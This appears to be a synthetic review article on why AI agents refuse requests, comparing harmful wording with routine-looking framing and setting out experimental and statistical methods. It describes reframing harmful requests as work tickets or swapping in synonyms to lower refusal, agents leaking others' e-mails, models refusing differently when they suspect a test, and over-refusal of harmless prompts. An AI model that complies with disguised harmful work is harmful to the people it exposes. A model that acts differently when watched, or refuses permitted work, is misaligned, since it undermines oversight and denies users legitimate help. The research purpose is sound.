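# Harmful Wording and Routine-Looking Tasks: What Decides Whether AI Agents Refuse

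## Refusal, harmful words and routine-looking tasks

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to decline requests that would help someone do harm, but the models still decline some harmless requests and go along with some harmful ones. One explanation is that they react to harmful-sounding words. Another is that they miss the harm in a request that looks like ordinary work. The problem has become more pressing as models have moved from answering questions to sending e-mails, moving files and making payments, because failing to refuse a harmful request then affects more than the conversation.

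*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contrasts "kill a Python process", a harmless phrase that means stopping a running program, with "kill a person", which has the same alarming verb. A harmful request can also sound routine, as when a stranger asks an office assistant program for its owner's e-mail records. In a case study in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), AI agents disclosed 124 e-mail records to people who were not their owners, and balked only at tasks that looked overtly suspicious, such as handing over the agents' own configuration files.

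### Agents, tool calls and refusals

An agent is a language model that can write text and also act through tools, a computer screen or a robot. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, list the standard parts: a language model that reasons and plans, modules that take in text, images or the output of tools, modules that act, and a memory. Laboratory agents often have fewer parts. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, for example, give an ordinary chat model only a set of tools, with no memory or planning module.

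Such an agent acts by making a tool call, a structured command that names an outside function and fills in its fields. The model writes the command and other software executes it. In the finance part of Gupta and colleagues' experiment, for example, one function starts a wire transfer. A filter can catch a harmful sentence before anyone reads it, but Li and colleagues point out that no filter can take back an e-mail the agent has already sent.

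Refusal here means declining a request because it is harmful. A model that declines because a tool is missing or a web page failed to load has not refused, even if its reply opens with "I can't". In *AgentHarm*, Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024) used a second model to grade replies and instructed it not to count messages about technical problems as refusals.

Replies in which the model objects and then helps anyway are harder to classify. Andriushchenko and colleagues count a reply as a refusal only when the whole reply is one. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, count any reply in which the model says it cannot, will not or may not do what the user asked. Röttger and colleagues put mixed cases in a separate class, partial refusal. The same reply can therefore be a refusal in one paper and compliance in another, so comparing refusal rates across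 papers requires some care.

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) note in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* that an agent must withhold the command as well as refuse in writing. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) observed that some models wrote a refusal but still made the harmful tool call, and some withheld the call but gave the harmful answer from memory. A refusal failure is any case in which the model helps with a harmful request, whether in text or through a tool call.

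The opposite error is over-refusal, the refusal of a harmless request. In *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) use the term whenever a model declines to answer even though a safe and plausible answer exists. One example is a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for.

### Two explanations and what each predicts

The idea that certain words trigger refusals goes back at least to Röttger and colleagues, who used the term "lexical overfitting" for a model's excessive sensitivity to particular words and phrases. They tested models from 2023. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, fully refused 38 percent of their harmless questions when it ran with its original standing instructions. It did worst on questions that placed an alarming phrase in a plainly safe setting, such as a video game, fully refusing 24 of 25. Zhang and colleagues give the clearest recent version of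 the explanation, in which refusal depends partly on which words a prompt contains, whether or not those words carry the meaning of the request. A word or phrase with harmful associations is called a lexical cue.

In the explanation from routine appearance, the model does have some grasp of what a harmful request looks like, but a task presented as office work does not look like one. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety*, study harmful intent that an attacker has rewritten as plausible work. Bugaud (2026), in *Unpredictable Safety*, offers two hypotheses about how this could succeed. Engineering language may strengthen the model's habit of following instructions until it outweighs the habit of refusing, or a claimed job title may make refusal less likely by lending authority. Bugaud presents these as guesses to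 test, alongside a version of the words explanation, and does not treat them as mutually exclusive.

The table gives the prediction for four kinds of request. The last column is for comparison with a model that judges requests by their consequences.

| Request | If words decide | If routine appearance decides | If meaning decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, with alarming words | Refusal | Compliance, provided it looks like ordinary work | Compliance |
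| Harmful, in plain words, with the purpose stated openly | Compliance | Refusal | Refusal |
| Harmful, in plain words, presented as routine work | Compliance | Compliance | Refusal |
| Harmful, with the harmful words kept, presented as routine work | Refusal | Compliance | Refusal |

Both explanations predict the third row, the mailbox case, so a model's compliance with a harmful task written in bland office language is no evidence for one over the other. The fourth row is more useful. If a model refuses a harmful request but carries it out when it is framed as a work assignment, with the harmful words still there, a reaction to those words cannot fully explain its behavior. The first row tests the words explanation with a harmless request, since a model that refuses the programmer's question has reacted to something other than harm.

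Real models may well do some of each, so it would be useful to know how much each factor changes the refusal rate. Measuring this requires experiments that vary the factors separately, such as factorial designs, which test every combination.

### Words, meaning and presentation

Much of the confusion in this area comes from failing to distinguish three properties of a request: its words, its overall meaning, and whether it looks like work. "Kill a Python process" and "kill a person" share a verb but differ in meaning. A writer can also replace a charged word with a neutral synonym without changing the meaning.

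Data from actual use seldom separate wording from meaning so clearly. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, analysed 2,390 prompts from a student competition in defending computer networks, where every request was legitimate. The three models, all from 2024, refused 30.5 percent of the prompts that contained terms such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2 percent of the rest, a ratio of 2.72. The models may have reacted to the words themselves, but the two groups may also differ in the tasks they contain, because the team sorted the students' original prompts by keyword.

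Campbell and colleagues then tried to predict the refusals, scoring each attempt on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Predictions based on security keywords and claims of authorization together scored only 0.572, while those based on a numerical representation of the whole prompt scored 0.827. The researchers conclude that the models respond to a prompt's overall resemblance to harmful material. That seems right but incomplete, because a representation of the whole prompt also encodes its vocabulary. The result is therefore strong evidence that refusals don't depend on a short list of forbidden words, but weaker evidence that they don't depend on word choice more broadly.

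Nawal and colleagues divide a request's meaning into its topic (a controlled substance, say), the operation it asks for (explaining how to produce the substance) and a modifier that sets the level of detail (step by step). The operation, or requested action, can change from harmful to harmless while the topic stays the same, as when someone asks about a drug's history instead of how to make it.

*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) places the same content inside twelve different tasks, including replying to it, continuing it, picking out its keywords and shuffling its words. Refusals differed from task to task. Some of that difference may be reasonable, since a continuation can restate harmful material in a way that a list of keywords hardly can. Changing the presentation therefore also changes the meaning slightly.

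Operational framing means presenting a harmful request as ordinary work, through professional language, a role the user claims or the form of a task. Experiments on routine-looking requests vary several different things.

Bugaud found four recurring kinds of professional presentation in a set of harmful prompts: engineering language, optimization language, a claim to hold some office or job, and an appeal to standard practice. It is hard to reword a prompt this way without changing anything else. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their work-like versions may also differ from the originals in perceived legitimacy, specificity and ambiguity, and that no human checked whether each scenario still asked for the same prohibited result. A professional role also does not always make models more likely to comply. In the competition data of Campbell and colleagues, the models refused 21.8 percent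 of prompts that mentioned authorization or a defensive role and 11.6 percent of those that did not.

Access to tools can change while the user's request stays the same. Rodríguez and colleagues keep each harmful prompt fixed and vary the setting across four conditions. The model only chats, receives instructions written for an agent but no tools, sees the tools but must answer in prose, or has the tools and is told to use them. Any difference in refusal between these conditions has to come from the setting, since the request's wording and meaning don't change.

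Sometimes the user never mentions the harm and the agent must infer it. *BARC-Bench* (2026) describes a manager who wants to schedule a meeting about an employee's departure. If the departure is not yet public, a descriptive title on a shared calendar leaks it. The manager has not disguised the request and may intend no harm. The agent should book the meeting under a neutral title, so counting refusals would not show whether it handled the task correctly.

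The papers use "operational" in different senses, which can mislead readers. Bugaud uses it for prompts that ask for help in committing a harm, and "analytical" for prompts that ask the model to identify the harm and recommend protections. An operational prompt in this sense can state its purpose bluntly. Liu and colleagues use "operational reframing" to mean almost the reverse, recasting a blunt request as plausible work. Nawal and colleagues use "requested operation" for the action the user asks for, harmful or not.

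### The test sets

Much of the later evidence relies on four collections of prompts from 2023 and 2024. The original scores are for models that developers have long since replaced, but researchers still use the prompts.

XSTest contains 250 harmless questions, 25 in each of ten types. Röttger and colleagues wrote them by hand, using vocabulary that resembles that of unsafe questions. Some use a word that also has a harmless meaning (executing a plan), some use a figure of speech (killing time), and others ask about definitions, historical events or the private details of fictional characters. Another 200 questions are unsafe contrasts, made by changing the harmless ones just enough to make them harmful. By 2024, Cui and colleagues judged the set too easy because Llama 3 70B, a strong model that year, could answer nearly all of the harmless questions properly.

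Their replacement, OR-Bench, is far larger and mostly machine-made. An open model with few safeguards wrote 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories, then rewrote each one into five that were meant to sound harmful but be safe. Three other models voted on whether the results were safe, and 80,000 prompts were kept. About 1,000 of them form a hard subset, which several leading models of the time had refused. A separate group of 600 toxic prompts is used to identify models that answer everything. Refusal rates on the hard subset are useful for comparing models, but they are a poor guide to how often ordinary users are refused, since Cui and colleagues picked those prompts because models had refused them. A few of those prompts may also be harmful, since the voting models passed 16 percent of toxic prompts as safe in a check against expert labels.

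The harmful requests come from *HarmBench* (2024), a set of 510 behaviours that most people would not want a public model to exhibit. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues assembled the set using the acceptable-use policies of four AI companies as a guide. It covers seven subject areas, including cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, misinformation and harassment. Of the 510 behaviours, 200 are plain self-contained requests, 100 ask for copyrighted text, 100 come with a passage of background, and the other 110 combine text with an image. The plain requests are the easiest to take apart and reassemble in a controlled experiment.

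AgentHarm uses tasks instead of questions. Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote 110 base tasks, ten for each of 11 harm categories, including fraud, cybercrime, harassment and terrorism. Each task has a detailed and an open-ended version, and each version comes with or without a hint about which tool to call first, which makes 440 tasks in all. To finish a task, the agent has to use two to eight of the set's 104 simulated tools.

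Each harmful task also has a harmless counterpart on the same topic, an early example of a benign twin. The twin of a task about ordering a forged passport has the agent report a lost passport to a consulate. The authors wrote the harmless versions to draw few refusals, and removing the harm also removed the alarming words. A difference in refusal rates therefore shows that a model distinguishes the two versions, but not whether it does so by the words or by the meaning.

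In an early comparison of chatting and acting, the same team wrote chat-only requests similar to 76 of the tasks. GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, refused 72.7 percent of these requests and 50 percent of the agent versions. Because the requests were not identical to the tasks, differences in wording may account for part of the gap. AgentHarm's tasks are also explicitly malicious by design, so they cannot be used to test how an agent behaves when the user leaves the harm unstated.

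## How to separate wording from framing in an experiment

None of the four test sets varies the wording and the framing of a request independently. To measure how much each contributes to refusals, an experimenter has to write new versions of the prompts in a two-by-two factorial design. Every harmful scenario appears in all four combinations of overt or plain wording and bare or routine framing.

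### Writing the prompts

The first step is to choose a harm and keep it the same in all four versions of the request. Suppose someone asks an office agent for a colleague's private e-mails without the colleague's consent. Each version needs the same colleague, the same e-mails and the same lack of consent, so that complying would do the same damage.

The overt version names the act with a charged verb such as "steal", and the plain version uses a neutral one such as "copy". Both must state that the colleague has not agreed. If the plain version left this out, it would give the model less evidence of harm as well as milder wording, and either could cause a drop in refusals.

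The routine version could be a work ticket from someone with a job title, as long as nothing in it makes the request legitimate. If the ticket came from an investigator with a valid court order, the model might be right to comply. An experimenter can also change one feature of the framing at a time. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of how harmful examples in a prompt affect a model's later answers, does this with a "format ladder". Each condition starts from the same eight harmful answers and changes a surface feature, such as the document header or the question-and-answer layout.

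Each of the four versions then needs a benign twin, which makes eight prompts per scenario. In the e-mail scenario, the twin could have the colleague ask for the copy. An overt twin also has to keep the alarming word but use it harmlessly. For example, the colleague might ask the agent to "steal back" their own messages from a failing server. Without the twins, an experimenter could not tell whether routine framing makes a model worse at recognizing harm or less likely to refuse any request.

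The last step is to check that all the versions mean the same thing. Readers who have not seen the other versions write down what the agent would do, to whom and with whose permission, and the experimenter rewrites or drops any version that readers understand differently from the rest. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) translated harmful prompts into five Indian languages and had native speakers check a small sample in each, partly to see whether the translations kept the harmful intent.

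### Main effects and interaction

Write R(overt, bare) for the refusal rate on harmful prompts with overt words and bare framing, and likewise for the other three combinations. The main effect of a factor is the change in refusal that it produces, averaged over both settings of the other factor:

Wording = ½ × { [R(overt, bare) − R(plain, bare)] + [R(overt, routine) − R(plain, routine)] }

Framing = ½ × { [R(overt, bare) − R(overt, routine)] + [R(plain, bare) − R(plain, routine)] }

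The interaction measures how far the effect of one factor depends on the other:

Interaction = [R(overt, routine) − R(plain, routine)] − [R(overt, bare) − R(plain, bare)]

The rates in this table are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Invented refusal rates | Bare framing | Routine framing |
|---|---|---|
| Overt words | 95% | 60% |
| Plain words | 70% | 20% |

Replacing the overt words lowers the refusal rate by 25 points when the framing is bare and 40 when it is routine, so wording has a main effect of 32.5 points. Routine framing lowers the rate by 35 points with overt words and 50 with plain ones, a main effect of 42.5. The interaction is 40 − 25 = 15 points. The two columns would be identical if only wording mattered, and the two rows would be identical if only framing mattered, so both affect this imaginary model's refusal rate.

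Framing had a larger effect than wording, 42.5 versus 32.5, but the size of each effect depends on how strongly the experimenter varied that factor. Replacing one charged verb is a weaker change than replacing five, and adding only a job title is a weaker change than adding a full work ticket. The comparison therefore holds for these prompts, and a different set could reverse it.

### The interaction depends on the scale

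The direction of the interaction depends on the scale used to measure refusal. In percentage points, the interaction is 15, which suggests that words matter more under routine framing. But statisticians often analyse yes-or-no outcomes in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds (here, the chance of refusal divided by the chance of no refusal). A refusal rate of 95 percent has odds of 19 to 1 and log-odds of 2.94, while 70 percent has log-odds of 0.85. Removing the overt words lowers the log-odds of refusal by 2.10 under bare framing and 1.79 under routine framing. The interaction on this scale is −0.31, so words appear to matter slightly less under routine framing.

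Both calculations are correct. They differ because log-odds give more weight to changes near 0 or 100 percent. *Refining Bayesian hierarchical MPT modeling*, a paper on statistical models of memory, compares a move from 0.85 to 0.95 with one from 0.55 to 0.65. Both are increases of ten percentage points, but the first more than triples the odds and the second raises them by about half. *Non-significant p-values?*, a paper on logistic regression (the standard analysis in log-odds), shows that even a model with no interaction in log-odds implies one when its results are converted back into probabilities.

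Some interactions disappear on another scale, as *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect* explains for yes-or-no judgments in psychology. The interaction in the invented example nearly disappears on the probit scale, which converts each rate into a position on the normal bell curve. Removing the overt words lowers the converted rate by 1.12 under bare framing and 1.09 under routine framing.

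An interaction is more secure when the effect changes direction, for example when overt words raise refusal under one framing and lower it under the other, because the reversal remains on any scale that keeps the rates in the same order. Without such a reversal, a paper that reports an interaction should give all four rates and name the scale. The main effects in the example are safer, since on any of these scales overt words raise refusal under both framings and routine framing lowers it for both kinds of words.

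### Sensitivity and threshold

The calculations above use only harmful prompts. A fall in refusals could therefore mean that the model has become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or that it can still tell them apart but is more reluctant to refuse. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people decide whether a faint signal is present, separates these two explanations.

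The theory assumes that each request gives the model some amount of evidence of harm, and that the model refuses when the evidence passes a threshold. Harmful requests give more evidence on average, but the two groups overlap. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a study of how language models decide when to act, defines the two quantities of interest in these terms. Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the groups in units of their spread, and the criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. With H for the refusal rate on harmful requests, F for the refusal rate on harmless ones and z for the conversion to the normal curve,

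d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

A higher d' means better discrimination. A higher c means a higher refusal threshold, so the model refuses less.

In a second invented example, a model under bare framing refuses 90 percent of harmful requests and 30 percent of their benign twins, which gives d' = 1.81 and c = −0.38. Under routine framing it refuses 60 percent and 5 percent, which gives d' = 1.90 and c = 0.70. The model separates the two groups about as well as before, but its threshold for refusing has risen. Someone who looked only at the harmful requests would see refusals fall by a third and could wrongly conclude that the model now misses much of the harm.

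Real models sometimes show this pattern. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, attached an empty white picture to requests that never mentioned one. With its reasoning mode on, MiMo-VL-7B-RL refused 90.7 percent of the harmful requests as text alone and 71.0 percent with the picture. Its refusal rate on harmless requests also fell, from 22.9 to 3.0 percent, and d' rose by 0.36.

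In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) applied the method to system prompts, the developer's instructions that precede a conversation. They kept the requests unchanged and tested 13 models with eight kinds of system prompt. Average discriminability (d') was 2.46 when the instructions favoured answering and 2.25 when they favoured relying on evidence. Response bias (the criterion) changed more, falling from 0.55 under instructions to answer to 0.30 under instructions to refuse, and it fell in all 13 models. The evidence is weaker for the three newest models, which were tested on only 28 to 30 requests each, compared with 850 for the others.

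Routine framing could make every request look less harmful by the same amount, or it could raise the level of apparent harm at which the model refuses. Both changes could produce the same refusal rates and would appear as a higher c. Signal detection can therefore show that a framing has not damaged discrimination, but refusal rates alone cannot show which change occurred. The formulas also assume that the evidence varies equally within the two groups, and they give no finite values when a rate is exactly 0 or 100 percent. To handle such rates, both teams use a standard correction that adds half a refusal to each count and one request to each total.

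### What else changes with the prompt

Nawal and colleagues ran a factorial experiment on tool calls. They acknowledge that their edits changed each request's meaning and vocabulary, how readily the model could act on it, and sometimes how natural it sounded. A model may respond differently to a request simply because it is worded awkwardly.

Routine framing also tends to make a prompt longer. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* controls for length by matching each safe document to its harmful partner within two words. Zhang, Feng and colleagues instead added neutral filler text with the same number of tokens as their blank image. The image had clearly shifted the threshold in 15 of the model settings they tested this way. The filler did not reproduce the shift in 11 of those, but in the other four it moved the threshold about as far as the image or further, so extra length could explain the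 shift for some models.

The exact phrasing also affects refusal rates. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) reports that small models refused more when a sentence before the request claimed legal authority. As a check, the study reworded two of these sentences, keeping the length and style the same, and tested them on one category of request. With the two versions of the lawyer sentence, a Llama model refused 11 and 12 times out of 200, while Apertus went from 34 refusals to 57. The direction of the effect held in both models, which supports the claim that authority was responsible. But the paraphrase alone moved Apertus by 11.5 points, as much as many framing effects a researcher might hope to detect. An experiment with one phrasing per condition can't separate the effect of the framing from the effect of the wording. Gupta and Tanwisuth, by contrast, wrote three variants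 for each condition.

Experimenters can also mistake an effect of topic for an effect of wording. In *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, Gemini-3.1-Pro refused 7.2 percent of harassment tasks at the first step and 1.4 percent of online fraud tasks. Harassment is easy to describe in ugly words and fraud in businesslike ones. If an experimenter took most of the overt prompts from harassment and most of the plain prompts from fraud, the difference in refusals between the topics would appear as a difference between overt and plain prompts. Writing all four versions of every scenario prevents this.

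### Failures that look like refusals

Graders can also mistake an agent's inability to do a task for refusal. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Brittle is Agent Safety?*, varied how well a task hid its harmful purpose and how many tool calls it needed. Refusals fell as the purpose became better hidden. They did not fall steadily as tasks grew longer, and some agents, including DeepSeek-V3.1, refused the longest tasks more often than the shortest. Ma and colleagues conclude that the agents were failing at the harder tasks and that this showed up as refusals. They add that a longer plan might also reveal more of the user's purpose.

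Benign twins help to decide between these readings. An agent that refuses only because a task is too hard for it should refuse harmless tasks too. When agents chose their own tools, Qwen3-32B refused 16 percent of the harmful tasks and 19 percent of the harmless ones, so its refusals are not evidence that it recognized harm. GPT-5 refused 78 percent of the harmful tasks and 8 percent of the harmless ones.

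The reverse error is to count every answer that isn't a refusal as harmful help. Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, put 50 harmful chemistry requests to models on their own and inside scientific software that supplied instructions and tools. GPT-6-Luna alone refused 46.0 percent and gave harmful help in 2.7 percent. Inside a system named DrugAgent, it refused only 8.7 percent and gave harmful help in 1.3 percent. Most of its replies there were neither refusals nor harmful help. The refusal rate alone would therefore suggest that safety had collapsed, even though harmful help became slightly less common. The researchers warn that technical errors are unlikely to keep preventing harm as models improve.

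An experiment needs to distinguish at least three outcomes: refusal, harmful help and failure. *SABER* (2026), a test of coding agents, uses the label "Incapable" for agents that avoid harm by abandoning the task or refusing needlessly. Clarifying questions should also have their own category, because many evaluations score them as refusals, as Gupta and Tanwisuth point out.

A phone agent may open the app and refuse halfway through, so *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* records both refusals at the first step and refusals at any point. First-step refusals are better for studying wording because they are closer to a reaction to the instruction itself. Refusals at any point also include cases where the agent notices the harm only after starting the task.

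### Errors by the judge

Most of these studies use another language model to label the answers. Let q₁ be the chance that this judge recognizes a real refusal and q₀ the chance that it correctly labels an answer that isn't one. If the true refusal rate is θ, the judge will on average report

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend estimating q₁ and q₀ from a sample that people have labelled, and then solving for the true rate:

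θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

If the judge is equally accurate in every condition, its errors shrink the measured difference between two conditions to q₀ + q₁ − 1 times the true difference. They can't reverse the difference as long as the judge does better than chance. If accuracy differs between conditions, the errors can reverse the difference even when the judge does better than chance.

Suppose, in another invented case, that a model refuses 60 percent of requests under both bare and routine framing. The judge labels 95 percent of non-refusals correctly under both framings. It labels 95 percent of refusals correctly under bare framing but only 80 percent under routine framing, where the model declines in polite office language. The measured refusal rates would then be 59 percent under bare framing and 50 percent under routine framing, and the nine-point difference would come entirely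 from the judge's errors.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal in real data, though in a comparison of two models' accuracy rather than of framings. On biology questions, the same judge had a q₀ + q₁ − 1 of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. A correction that assumed the judge was equally accurate on both indicated with high confidence that the wrong model was more accurate. A framing experiment should therefore have people label a sample from each of the four combinations of wording and framing, since a single pooled sample would hide differences in the judge's accuracy.

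It also helps if the judge doesn't know which condition an answer came from. In the study by Garg and colleagues, the judge saw the request and the answer but not the text that varied. This is harder with a routine-looking prompt, because the framing is part of the request, but the experimenter can give the judge a fixed description of the harm instead of the request. Zhang, Feng and colleagues added a second judge, which agreed with the first on 95.3 percent of 85,927 answers. Whenever a shift was clear under both judges, it went in the same direction under both. This agreement is reassuring, though two language models can make the same mistake. SEAM, a test of computer agents, uses server logs to score what the agent did.

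### Prompts that look like tests

Overt prompts have another problem that careful editing can't fully remove. Few people who want a colleague's e-mails would ask an assistant to "steal" them, so a model may treat a bluntly criminal request as a safety test. If it refuses for that reason, researchers will wrongly attribute the refusal to the alarming wording itself.

Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, measured how a model's suspicion that it is being tested relates to refusal. They used Qwen3-32B, an open model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They chose the 55 harmful prompts from the FORTRESS safety test that most often led the model to remark that it might be under test, and collected 500 answers to each. A second model then sorted the reasoning by the kind of test it mentioned.

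| Test mentioned in the reasoning | Share of answers | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1% | 34.7% |
| Of what the model can do | 10.4% | 42.6% |
| Of what the model is willing to do | 10.9% | 79.8% |
| Both | 7.2% | 54.1% |
| Unspecified | 4.0% | 77.2% |

The remaining answers were too short to grade. Prompts differ in how often they raise suspicion, so part of the gap could come from the prompts themselves. When Zhuang and Aranguri compared answers to the same prompts, refusal was still 32.1 points higher in answers that mentioned a safety test than in those that mentioned a capability test. This is still only a correlation, since a model already inclined to refuse may be more likely to mention safety testing.

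They therefore changed the reasoning directly. For each of 52 prompts, they took one answer that didn't mention a test, replaced a sentence of its reasoning with a remark about testing, and had the model continue from there 50 times. The model refused 58.7 percent of the time after a remark that mentioned only testing, 48.8 percent after one saying the user might be testing its ability to follow complex instructions, and 70.7 percent after one about its ability to refuse. Ten of the 11 more specific remarks moved refusal in the expected direction, up for safety and down for capabilities, although several of the shifts were small.

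The 21.9-point difference between the two extremes is good evidence that what the model believes about the test affects its answer. It probably overstates the effect, because a sentence about the "ability to refuse" also puts the idea of refusal into the model's reasoning. A remark about testing its "boundaries" produced refusals 60.4 percent of the time, hardly more than the general remark. The difference also fell to 4.6 points without the 21 prompts that contributed most to it. All 12 remarks produced a higher refusal rate than the 42.3 percent in the original 52 answers, but the experiment did not test a sentence on an unrelated subject, so it cannot show how much of that rise came from the interruption.

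The researchers also deleted the model's own remarks about testing. In about two thirds of the continuations, the same kind of remark came back, usually within a few sentences. The model's suspicion that it is being tested therefore seems to come largely from the prompt and the reasoning before the remark. The study did not vary the wording of the requests, so we don't yet know which features of a prompt cause the suspicion.

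Garg and colleagues directly varied how much reason a model had to suspect a test. They gave four open models 199 harmful and 200 harmless requests in English and five Indian languages, each with a short note in front. Compared with no note, a note announcing a scored safety test raised refusal of harmful requests by 13.8 points on average and of harmless ones by 3.9. In English alone, the increases were 10.6 and 1.1 points. Two other notes said the conversation was being logged, one for product improvement and the other for review by a safety team. Neither contained the word "test", but the models refused harmful requests 4.6 points more often with the safety-team note. These models ran without written reasoning, so the effect does not require a model to discuss the test first.

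An effect of that size could account for much of a modest wording effect. In the four-way design, it would most likely inflate the refusal rate in the overt, bare combination, which would exaggerate the effects of both wording and framing. Counting remarks about testing in each combination would show whether suspicion is uneven. Adding the test notice as a third factor would be a stronger check. If the gap in refusals between overt and plain wording narrows when every prompt announces a test, suspicion may have produced part of that gap, unless it narrowed only because refusal rates had little room left to rise.

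### Paired answers and resampling

Because each scenario appears in every version, the analysis should compare answers to the same scenario across versions. Some scenarios draw refusals however the experimenter words them, and others never do. Both kinds provide little evidence about the effect of wording, and treating all the answers as unrelated hides which scenarios' answers changed between versions.

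The McNemar test, which Garg and colleagues use, counts only the scenarios where the model refuses one version but not the other. In an invented set of 100 scenarios under bare framing, with the rates from the first example, the model refuses both versions of 68 scenarios and neither version of 3. It refuses only the overt version of 27 and only the plain version of 2, which gives the totals of 95 and 70. If wording made no difference, those 29 scenarios should split about evenly between the two directions, and a split as lopsided as 27 to 2 would occur by chance less than twice in a million experiments. The test doesn't measure the size of the effect, so Zhang, Feng and colleagues also report the logarithm of the ratio between the two counts, after adding 0.5 to each.

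Fifty scenarios in four versions, with ten answers to each version, produce 2,000 answers, but those answers cover only fifty scenarios. Collecting more answers per prompt reduces the effect of randomness in the model's output, but it doesn't show whether the result would hold for other harms. The usual solution is a bootstrap, in which the analyst randomly draws fifty scenarios from the original fifty, allowing repeats and keeping all versions and answers of each drawn scenario together. The analyst recalculates the main effects and the interaction for each draw and repeats this thousands of times. The uncertainty interval for each effect is the range containing the middle 95 percent of its results.

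Benign twins should be resampled together with their harmful versions because they share a scenario. Zhang, Feng and colleagues resampled their harmful and harmless requests separately, which was right for their data because the two sets were not twins. An experiment on many models also needs a stricter standard for each model, since some effects will look clear by chance. When Zhang, Feng and colleagues widened their intervals to allow for 22 comparisons, 16 of the 17 clear shifts remained clear.

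## How much single words change refusal

Zhang and colleagues tested whether adding or replacing a single word in a request changed how often eight open models refused it. The models ranged from Qwen3.5-0.8B, with 0.8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), to Qwen3.5-27B, with 27 billion. Each model received every prompt at least ten times in an ordinary chat, which gave a refusal rate for each prompt.

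### Adding a word and replacing one

In the first test, the researchers took 130 harmful prompts that all eight models had answered at least some of the time. They added one unrelated word to each prompt, taken from a list of 99 words with harmful associations. When the word came at the end of the prompt, the refusal rate rose by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model. When the same word came in the middle, the rate rose by at most 21 points, and the smallest model showed no measurable change. The models should have refused these prompts because the requests were harmful, but an irrelevant word caused the additional refusals.

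The second test used harmless prompts from OR-Bench's hard subset that the models had refused. Replacing one word with a synonym that had no harmful associations lowered refusal by 3 to 28 points. Replacing an unimportant word in the same prompts, as a control, changed refusal by 2 points at most.

These figures are for the most influential word in each prompt, not a typical one. To find it, the researchers deleted each word in turn and checked which deletion most reduced an internal signal linked to refusal. Some of the synonyms also changed the request. Two other language models compared the original and edited prompts. One classified 61 percent of the swaps as keeping the same request, and the other classified 79 percent that way. Among the swaps that both accepted, refusal fell by 2 to 16 points. This range is probably the better estimate of the effect of wording alone, although no person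 checked the meanings.

Zhang and colleagues also replaced words in harmful prompts that the models had refused. The table compares the results with those of a second run on harmless prompts, in which they used the word ranking described below to choose which word to replace.

| Model | Unrelated harm word added at the end | Synonym in harmless prompts | Synonym in harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
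| Qwen3.5-0.8B | +10 | −14.5 | −15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | +38 | −24.6 | −19.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | +37 | −27.8 | −11.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +46 | −23.2 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +49 | −28.7 | −7.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +29 | −5.2 | −22.6 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | +18 | −26.1 | −12.4 |
| Phi-4-mini | +11 | −20.4 | −17.4 |

The refusal rate fell by an average of 21 percentage points on harmless prompts and 14 on harmful ones. In the three largest Qwen models, the drop on harmful prompts was less than half the drop on harmless ones. Llama's refusal rate fell more on harmful prompts, partly because it refused only 13 percent of the harmless prompts to begin with, so that rate had little room to fall.

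The effect on harmful prompts shrinks to between 1 and 10 points among the swaps that both judging models accepted. These figures exclude the quarter of harmful prompts for which the researchers found no synonym that kept the meaning without a harmful association. Harmful answers also increased less than refusals fell. Their share rose by at most 4 points, according to a guard model (a separate classifier that screens text for harm).

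The smaller effect on harmful prompts may not hold everywhere. On XSTest's unsafe questions, swapping in a synonym lowered refusal by 16 to 31 points, compared with 1 to 13 on its safe ones. The models probably refused few of the safe questions before the swap, which would leave less room for a drop.

### A shared internal direction

Words as different as "bomb" and "illegal" might increase refusals in separate ways or through a common process inside the model. To find out, Zhang and colleagues examined the model's internal state just before the model starts its answer. This state is the long list of numbers the model computes at each position in the text.

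They used a crossed design, in which every prompt meets every word. They paired 24 harm words with neutral words of the same length, such as "bomb" with "garden", and added both members of each pair to the end of 96 prompts. This gave 2,304 combinations of prompt and pair. For prompt p and pair w, they subtracted the state with the neutral word from the state with the harm word:

D(p, w) = h(p, harm word) − h(p, neutral word)

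The subtraction removes the effect of the prompt itself and of adding any word at all. The researchers then split the remaining difference into four parts:

D(p, w) = μ + A(p) + B(w) + I(p, w)

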